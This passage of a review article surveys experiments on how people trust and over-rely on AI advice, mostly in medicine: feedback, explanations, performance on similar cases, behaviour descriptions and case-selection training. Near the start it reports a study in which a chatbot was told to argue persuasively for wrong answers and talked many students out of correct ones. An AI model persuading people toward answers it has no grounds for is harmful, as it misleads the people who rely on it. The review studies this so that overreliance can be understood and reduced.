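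On the fifth question, every student received wrong advice. The researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly and felt very sure about, so anyone who switched answers was relying on the system when it was wrong. The table gives the share of students who switched.

| Form of advice | Feedback, right four times | Feedback, wrong four times | No feedback, right four times | No feedback, wrong four times |
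|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reasons | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. The reasons therefore increased overreliance, whether or not students had feedback. The researchers had told the chatbot which side to argue and to be as persuasive as possible, so its reasons didn't explain how it had reached its answer. But students couldn't tell that from reading them, and the reasons a language model gives for its own mistake may read much the same.

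Feedback protected students from wrong advice when the chatbot had a bad record, but not when it had a good one. Of the students who had seen it answer four questions correctly, two-thirds let it talk them out of their own correct answer to a fifth. Four correct answers are very weak evidence of reliability, since at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%.

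In an earlier experiment without feedback, students noticed some of the errors. When the chatbot disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the consistently wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the other one. But resisting some of its bad arguments did not make them more cautious about that chatbot. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, they followed both chatbots about 90% of the time.

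In these experiments, people mostly started out trusting the chatbot, and feedback helped mainly by reducing their trust in a bad one. In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, feedback raised trust, probably because the model was good and people had started out fairly sceptical of a bare number. The effect of feedback on trust therefore probably depends on how good the model is and how much people trust it at first.

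Ahn and colleagues suggest that outcomes matter so much because people judge machines by their results and other people by their intentions. The last experiment by Jones and colleagues, which compared a language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback, fits this idea. On the last question, people followed the language model 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, so the two groups differed in more than who gave the advice.

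### Performance on similar cases

A single accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide which outputs to override. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but telling them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

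A system might be right for 95% of all patients but for only 24 of the last 40 who were taking a drug that slows the heart. A doctor who sees the second figure beside such a patient's score has a reason to check the score, even if she has never treated anyone on that drug and doesn't know why the system is less accurate for these patients. In Lee and See's terms, the figure makes her trust more specific. Without it, she would need hundreds of cases to find the pattern herself.

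But this figure can be calculated only if someone has collected the outcomes, and 24 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 43% and 75%. Like displays of similar past cases, the figure can also mislead the doctor if the software ignores the drug when choosing which patients to compare.

Participants made better decisions with this information but did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues take this to suggest that people learn how far to trust a system "through exposure rather than explanation". The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the study varied what people were told about the system's performance, and the people who did best had a more relevant figure, not more experience. To show that exposure matters, researchers would have to vary the number of cases people see or check whether their decisions improve from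 the first case to the last. The finding on reported understanding doesn't support it either, because people can use a good figure without understanding the system.

The paper is for people who design and teach clinical decision support, but its abstract does not identify the "participants" as physicians. The result justifies testing such figures in hospitals, where doctors may respond differently from lay people.

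### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found that people who saw a simple model's workings could predict its outputs better than people who saw a black box. But they followed the model no more closely, and they were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. So an explanation that passes a simulatability test can still make people worse at catching a model's mistakes, which is the task that matters most to the patient.

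Explanations have helped in other experiments, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies suggesting that the benefit depends on the task. The first two studies used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 49% but made them more confident.

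In the second study, 100 people each did ten puzzles. In every group that had an AI, the AI was right on six. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities for each possible answer corrected 38%. This difference was just short of statistically significant. The two groups also had different AI models, so the wording of one model's explanations may matter as much as the format.

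The third study gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Here written explanations from a language model helped a great deal:

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
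| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. Of the 24 points they gained over people who saw just the answer, 16 came from following right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones. So the explanations seem to have helped with both parts of appropriate reliance, though people still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

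The evidence that people left fewer errors uncorrected is weaker than the evidence that their accuracy improved. Each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for corrections and for accuracy, which is probably a mistake in one of them. A person who rejects a wrong answer but picks another wrong one counts as failing to correct the error, so the figures don't measure exactly how often people went along with the AI.

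Cohen and colleagues conclude that support should match the task. One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check a written argument about a logic question against the text, sentence by sentence. To check a description of a visual pattern, they have to work through most of the puzzle themselves, which is hard for people who need the AI's help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea about the effort of checking in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide, more or less deliberately, whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation showed the AI's proposed route as a line on the maze, so people could see whether it went through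 a wall.

Showing people a drawn route through the maze made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, because they could find the exit with little effort. In the hardest mazes, people who weren't shown the route tended to accept the AI's answer because checking it meant solving the whole maze. Showing the route reduced this overreliance. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money by being right.

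An explanation therefore seems to reduce overreliance when it makes an output much easier to check than to work out, and when the person has a reason to check. Three inputs listed beside a sepsis score seldom make the score that easy to check, because a nurse can't recalculate it from them. They can in particular cases, such as when the heart-rate sensor had slipped. The rings on the lung scans regularly made outputs easy to check without giving any reasons, because they showed radiologists where to look. The breast radiologists had so little time for each patient that even a quick check may have taken too long.

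Explanations can also reduce people's dependence on a system by teaching them the task. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), researchers gave 150 people either ordinary phishing warnings or warnings that pointed out what was suspicious. Those who saw the explained warnings became better at recognising phishing, even when no warning appeared, and people who had known least about online security improved most. This doesn't necessarily mean they could tell when the detector was wrong. But people who can spot a fake login page themselves can check the detector against their own judgement, rather than having to judge it by how convincing its warnings sound.

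## Experiments with professionals as participants

Most participants in the experiments on trust were students or online volunteers. A doctor can compare a system's output with what she knows about the patient, and its explanation with what she knows about medicine. This knowledge should help her catch errors, but it might also lead her to accept a bad explanation because it fits what she already believes.

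There is some evidence for both. Xu and colleagues tested several ways of explaining an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the experiments and reports that explanations written by a language model increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, among lay people. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that doctors' trust in an explanation depended on whether it matched their medical knowledge. Students' trust depended more on whether the explanation was faithful to the model, though that result was not always statistically significant. Doctors who judge explanations by their medical knowledge would probably approve of a list that names fever, even if the score came from an order for a blood culture.

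### Where physicians look when the advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while they treated a mannequin in a hospital's simulation suite. Each physician examined the mannequin, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription. The AI was fictional, and the researchers had deliberately made some of its recommendations dangerous.

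Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on each explanation rose by a quarter, from about 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but the study was too small to distinguish this from chance. It therefore does not show that physicians turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong, though they may have done so a little.

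They may not have needed to. The unsafe doses were extreme, and physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. For fluids, the difference was similar whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. The explanations also couldn't have helped much, because the researchers showed the same ones for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A real system that recommended a dangerous dose might have produced an explanation that looked odd.

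Afterwards, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. Their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on what users report. That seems right, but gaze is also an imperfect measure, because a physician can find a bar chart useful after a glance and spend much longer on a paragraph that doesn't help.

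### When the model is biased or leaves something out

A much larger trial tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's systematic errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, as The Hospitalist reported. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy (HealthDay, 2023), and six others came with a prediction.

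According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023), clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions with image explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than they had been unaided. A biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for this. The loss was about 2.6 times the gain from the standard model with explanations.

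The 4.4 points combine the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) separated the two in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with a heat map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and some of it could be due to practice.

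A heat map can't show information the model doesn't use. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested this kind of error with 23 professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. Their tool, CORONET, gives advice on whether to admit such a patient, based only on the severity of the COVID-19. The researchers wrote ten cases. In two of them, the patient needed admission because of the cancer or its treatment, but CORONET wrongly advised discharge. One of these patients had kidney trouble three days after chemotherapy.

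For the first five cases, participants saw a score and a recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot of all the patients in the training data, arranged by score and coloured by outcome. The plot included patients who had died after getting scores low enough for discharge, so participants saw some of the system's track record as well as explanations of its scores.

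Participants' ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. Wysocki and colleagues conclude that the explanations did little to help people understand the model's limitations, but they also report less automation bias, help with ambiguous cases and, for some participants, more confirmation bias. Each half of the experiment had one misleading case and the order was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't measure precisely how explanations affected the detection of errors. A one-sentence note that CORONET doesn't account for complications of cancer might have been more useful than either chart.

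Checkable evidence seems more promising than a heat map, but it can also mislead doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 decisions by 46 physicians, who made some of them with help from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites sources. CORA was more often right when physicians judged that a citation supported its answer. Physicians who saw such support were more likely to adopt correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, presumably because supporting citations are usually a good sign and therefore hard to doubt.

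### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used prototypes, showing which parts of the image resembled parts of images from the model's training data.

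Working alone, the clinicians misjudged the age of the fetus by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimates reduced this error to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant (p = 0.6). The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying it. They were experts in ultrasound but not in this task, since clinicians normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

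The explanations affected participants very differently. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that predicted these reactions, such as age, clinical experience or earlier opinions of AI, and found none. With ten participants, they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

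Because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right, the researchers counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician used whichever estimate was closer to the truth, the model's or her own. Clinicians did this in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. In the last stage, they wrongly ignored the model about twice as often as they wrongly followed it. They became slightly more confident in their estimates at each stage, but they didn't trust the model more after seeing explanations. If anything, they trusted it less, perhaps because it had compared features they wouldn't have used themselves.

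Clinicians who said that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). They seem to have had better self-knowledge than the physicians in the eye-tracking study, although this study compared ratings with accuracy and that one compared them with gaze. The correlation may also have arisen without self-knowledge. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so anyone whom the explanations persuaded to follow it more closely would usually have improved. With a worse model, the same clinicians might have found the explanations just as helpful while their estimates got worse.

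People's reports about their own reliance can also be wrong. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, examines how people work with AI recommendations in analytic tasks. Participants who got more explainable recommendations said they relied on the AI more, but they did not follow it more. An agency that evaluated the tool by questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that more explainable recommendations increased reliance.

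Experienced professionals were more accurate with the more explainable recommendations, even though those who considered themselves experts engaged with them reluctantly. If people follow advice no more often than before and still make better decisions, they may have become better at choosing which advice to follow. Explanations would then have helped in a way that average reliance doesn't measure. Another possibility is that people put in more effort. When Hood let professionals choose how much explanation they got, their accuracy improved whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. This suggests that having some control made them work harder at the task, whatever the explanation contained.

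### Physicians who improved on poor advice

Professionals can sometimes make good use of even bad advice. In Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues' *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six complicated sepsis patients described in writing. The advice came from a real model whose recommendations looked better overall than clinicians' actual decisions in the records of 6,928 earlier patients. However, that advantage shrank significantly in some kinds of complex case and may have disappeared. A physician who knew only the overall result would have trusted the model too much with these six patients.

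The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and hid the advice for one case to see how physicians did without it. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
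| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation were right far more often than the recommendation was, but physicians working alone also beat it, with 47.1% correct. The improvement over working alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077). The poor advice therefore didn't lower these physicians' accuracy, and it may have raised it.

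The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Physicians chose the AI's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen it. The increase was about the same for good and poor advice, which looks like overreliance. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it on the grid, and these choices were optimal much more often than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this adapting the advice, and it may be one way the AI helped. Seven participants also wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, one because it felt as if someone was watching.

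Adapting the system's recommendation by moving one step on the grid works only if the recommendation is already close to the best treatment. With six cases, it is hard to know how often errors in real advice are that small. Still, the physicians corrected the advice using what they knew about sepsis, without any explanation or feedback on earlier cases.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an invented disease and an invented drug, so participants had no prior knowledge of either and had to judge an AI by its results alone. The researchers recruited people online who said they were doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 105 participants in one experiment and 118 in another. The participants averaged more than ten years of experience.

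Each doctor saw 60 patients with the fictitious Lyndsay syndrome, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor read the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the doctor rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

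The patients' labels were meaningless. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the researchers counted the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
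| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Doctors treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often in both experiments, and rated the drug as more effective for them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, just as lay people did in an earlier version of the task. The earlier version did not attribute the labels to an AI, so a label from any apparent authority may have a similar effect.

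With the working drug, the doctors' own decisions made the labels look correct. A typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. She would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second because she had treated more people in the first. To find the mistake, she had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

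She also had very little evidence about the drug's effect on the favoured group, since she left only about three of those patients untreated. An estimate based on so few patients has a margin of error of almost 50 points, so her rating of 69.5 didn't really conflict with what she had seen. But such chance errors would mostly cancel out when averaged over 105 doctors, so the higher average for the favoured group suggests that doctors were relying on the label.

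The results for the useless drug are stronger evidence that experience failed to correct doctors' beliefs. About 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the doctor did, so she saw nothing to support the labels. She left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway. She should have concluded from this that the drug did little, but doctors still rated it 47.2 for this group.

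Part of the overrating may come from how doctors understood the question. In both experiments, the doctors' ratings for the favoured patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have reported that figure and forgotten the untreated patients. But treated patients with the other label recovered just as often, so this can't explain why doctors rated the drug lower for them.

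Vinas and colleagues consider another defence of the doctors. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, so they might reasonably have assumed that it had. This could justify their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings of what the drug had done for the patients they had just seen.

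These doctors had better conditions for learning than almost any professional has at work, because they learned each outcome immediately and the system never changed. But unlike in the lay experiments where feedback helped, an outcome didn't show whether the AI had been right about that patient, since someone who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway. To test the labels, a doctor would have had to treat both groups alike for a while and leave enough patients in each untreated, much as the hotline workers changed one detail and reran the score. On a real ward, a doctor could seldom justify withholding a drug that might work just to test the software.

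### What professionals say would earn their trust

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41 about what they base their trust in AI on. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, although participants still wanted explanations to support their work. They trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with clinical decisions, regardless of their earlier experience with it.

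Validation means evidence that somebody has tested the system properly, so these professionals valued a formal track record more than reasons. But they were giving opinions rather than deciding whether to follow advice. People may name validation when a researcher asks what matters, then respond to other things when treating a patient.

Familiarity with AI may also matter, but its role is harder to interpret. *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence* surveyed health professionals in Spain and found that those more familiar with AI trusted it more. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already liked AI may have sought it out. Neither survey shows whether familiar users trust the right outputs. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors became familiar with a classification over 60 patients, although it was worthless.

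### From one session to months of work

Sivaraman's physicians typically finished in 18 minutes, and those in the simulation suite spent about five minutes on each patient. Experiments this short mostly measure how professionals react to a system that is new to them. Hood found that people who didn't consider themselves experts accepted recommendations more readily when the display changed each time, and every display is new to participants in a first session.

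Explanations could become more or less useful with time. A nurse who has read several hundred lists of factors might notice that those headed by a recent operation usually belong to false alarms, a pattern nobody could learn from six cases. Or she might stop reading the lists. Participants in an experiment have little else to do, while the sepsis-alert users who had worked with their system for months said they had no time to study its explanations.

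Researchers also need to include many errors so that they have enough responses to measure. If a system gives dangerous advice once in 500 cases, a doctor may use it for months before she sees an example. The physicians who stared at the unsafe doses knew that they were in a study and had seen only a few patients in it. Research on rare events gives some reason to doubt that they would look as carefully after 499 sensible recommendations.

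Researchers also can't create familiarity with a system in an afternoon. It grows as colleagues compare experiences, hear about a missed diagnosis or watch a senior doctor override the system and turn out to be right. Early impressions may not last either. In the ultrasound study, clinicians' comfort with the idea of using such a model in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 after three sets of images. A few months of seeing the model's estimates beside their own measurements might have restored their confidence or reduced it further.

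## Training that chooses which cases people see

A nurse may see a thousand patients before she has seen 30 who take drugs that slow the heart. A hospital with good records could show her 30 such patients in an afternoon, each with the system's output and what happened to the patient. She would still be learning from observed behaviour, but somebody would have chosen the cases. In practice she might have time for only ten, and she would have to apply what she learned to patients who weren't quite like any of them.

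### Choosing the cases

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses which cases a person studies. The algorithm is based on a simple model of the learner. Before training, she has a habit, such as handing a case to the system whenever she feels unsure. Each case she studies replaces that habit for similar cases, which she then leaves to whichever did better on the studied case, herself or the system. She falls back on her habit when a new case resembles none that she studied.

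The training's success depends a lot on how widely a clinician applies each lesson. After seeing the system fail on a patient who takes a beta blocker, she might conclude that it fails on patients taking beta blockers, on patients taking any heart drug, or on everyone over 70. The algorithm that selects the cases therefore also chooses how similar another patient must be for each lesson to apply, and the training tries to teach both the case and that range.

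To make its choice, the algorithm uses past cases with known answers. It looks for the teaching set D that minimises

$$L(D) = \sum_i \ell\big(M_i(D),\, y_i\big)$$

where M_i(D) is the final decision on past case i after the learner has studied D, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ is the cost of getting it wrong. Finding the best set is too slow, so the algorithm adds one case at a time, always the one that would prevent the most remaining errors. If learners behave as the model assumes and never stretch a lesson too far, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would bring.

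Suppose a nurse follows the system for every patient, although she would be right about 90% of them on her own. Among 1,000 past patients, 200 had just had surgery, and the system was wrong about 25% of them. Another 30 were taking a heart-slowing drug, and it was wrong about 20% of those. Teaching her to judge the surgical patients herself would prevent 30 errors (the system's 50 minus her 20). The lesson about the drug would prevent only three, so the algorithm would select it much later, if at all. A hospital could have it taught earlier by giving those errors more weight.

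If the nurse were also wrong about 25% of surgical patients, the first lesson would prevent no errors. The algorithm therefore needs information about where people go wrong as well as where the system does. In one simulation, learners with no training fell 16.7 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. Training on thirty chosen cases cut the shortfall to 6.4 points when the algorithm had the learners' error rate for each kind of case, but only to 13.5 points when it didn't.

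The lesson on each case has four steps:

1. The learner answers the case or hands it to the AI.
2. She sees the right answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have handed the case over.
3. She sees two more cases, one just inside the range of the lesson and one just outside it, with words that are typical of the cases inside.
4. She writes down a rule about when to use the AI, which she can reread later.

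### Half the learners found the pattern

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and a simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people studied nine cases chosen by the method, another 50 studied cases chosen with the help of LIME, and 50 had no teaching. All 150 then answered 15 new questions, seven of which the AI could answer.

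The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 and the untaught group 57.6, so teaching brought no overall gain. However, the comparison probably understates the effect of teaching, because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught groups had to rely on what they had learned.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the main group wrote down the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too general, saying the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Of the 50 people who saw the LIME cases, only 14 got the rules right. People in the main group with the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but this may be because careful workers were better at both tasks.

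Knowing the right rules often wasn't enough for people to hand over the right questions. The AI was always right or always wrong on a topic, so people who followed the right rules should have scored close to 100 on the questions they handed over, at least on topics they had studied, but people who knew the rules scored 53. They may also have been tempted to let the AI answer because that was less work than reading the passage.

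The lessons did not cover two of the 11 topics. On those two, the questions that people handed over after taking the lessons scored 43, compared with 51 on the topics they had studied. There were too few such questions to rule out chance, but the learner model predicts this kind of drop, because a lesson about musicians doesn't help with an unfamiliar topic.

### Putting the pattern into words

If half the learners can't name the pattern, software could do it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues first recorded how people did a task with and without an AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it could have helped.

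A language model described each group after reading 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The software then looked for cases outside the group that fitted the description and cases inside it that didn't, and the language model revised the description. For one group of road pictures, the first description mentioned highways at night but missed that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. Comparing the group with pictures of busy streets corrected this.

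In the main experiment, people judged whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79% of the time. Each group had about 50 people.

| What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% |
| AI | 77.2% |
| AI, after practice with feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% |
| AI, after lessons with descriptions | 82.6% |
| AI, with advice on when to use it but no lessons | 81.4% |
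| AI, after lessons and with the advice | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without them, a statistically significant gain. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain this gain, because practice with feedback alone brought no significant improvement. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may have come from practising and seeing the answers.

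All participants had also read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several types of picture, so the lessons could help only by adding to that information. Some of the figures were hard to use. For example, the AI was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights, but participants could apply that figure only after deciding whether a picture contained traffic lights, which was the task itself.

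In a second experiment, on exam questions, the lessons had no effect. People were right 52.8% of the time alone, 75.0% with answers from GPT-3.5 and 74.4% when they had also taken the lessons. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They judged a group of questions worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong, and found several such groups in the same exam. The 2023 method did not reliably find these groups. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common sometimes worked better.

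Stringham and colleagues also question accuracy as the measure of success. A person may know that the model is weak on a subject and still be unable to answer the question herself. At their cut-off, the model is right two-thirds of the time, while people working alone were right about half the time, so the average participant would have done best to follow the model even where it was weak. Teaching did help people predict whether the model would get a question right, but knowing when a system fails improves decisions only if the person has a better alternative.

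### Behaviour descriptions

A hospital can also tell people the pattern without any lessons. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) defines a behaviour description as a short statement of how a system performs on one type of case. For the nurse, it might be "This system is right for 80% of patients taking drugs that slow the heart."

An explanation of one output leaves the clinician to judge whether its reasons are good. A description of the system's errors on patients taking a certain type of drug is the same for every such patient. It comes from comparing outputs with outcomes, so it shows how often the system is wrong about these patients but not why. It also names the group, which a figure calculated from similar past cases does not, so the clinician can recognise the next such patient without help.

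Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 crowd workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had a simulated AI, and 25 had the AI plus descriptions of its behaviour. Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one special group and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared only beside the ten cases in those two groups.

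When judging reviews, people with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by 6 to 22 points, allowing for chance. For birds, the difference was 0 to 16 points. They were not significantly more accurate overall in either task than people who had the AI without descriptions. The descriptions made no difference on satellite images, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

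The benefit was clearest for two species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart without the AI, but did worse when they saw its answers, which were often wrong. Warning people that the AI confused the two species restored their accuracy, because they then knew what to check and could check it by looking at the bird.

With fake reviews, the warnings didn't help on the cases they described. This is surprising because a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, anyone who reverses its answer on those reviews will be right on 80%. Participants apparently didn't work this out, or didn't trust it enough to act on it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a description has to show people how to correct the system as well as when to doubt it.

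They also think the descriptions led people to follow the AI more on ordinary cases, because tying errors to a named group makes the other outputs look safer. That is plausible, but people with descriptions did not do significantly better on the ordinary cases than people with the AI alone, and ratings of trust didn't change.

### Practice on hard cases

Choosing which cases people see can also teach them about their own limits. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time, on easy and hard cases alike. In their second experiment, 162 students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and could ask for the algorithm's answer. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays but did little better than guessing on hard ones. The best strategy was to ask on every hard display and never on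 an easy one.

Students used the algorithm selectively. Those who had practised on both kinds of display asked for its help on 40% of hard displays and 8% of easy ones. Those who had practised only on easy displays asked for help on 30% of hard displays and 8% of easy ones. Everyone had learned during practice whether each answer was right, so the experiment can't show how students would have behaved without feedback. Further summaries of their scores made no overall difference to how often they asked for help. In a later experiment, a hint that spelled out the best strategy made no overall difference either.

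Practice on hard cases clearly increased sensible use of the algorithm. Even then, students asked it far less often than they should have, and all the groups together averaged 61% on hard displays when they could have reached 70%. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to get better at the task themselves, a motive that trainee doctors probably share.

The students didn't need to learn where the algorithm failed, because its errors were unrelated to how difficult a case was. A real system may make errors on the same blurred scans that a radiologist finds hard. Handing it the hard cases would then help much less.

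### Training professionals

A badly chosen set of cases can do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would find the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

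No group started with a more representative set, so it is unclear how much the first ten cases contributed. But ten correct outputs in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and a vendor's demonstration could easily consist of ten good cases. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a trainer who fabricated the AI's outputs could teach people to rely on it whenever the trainer wished.

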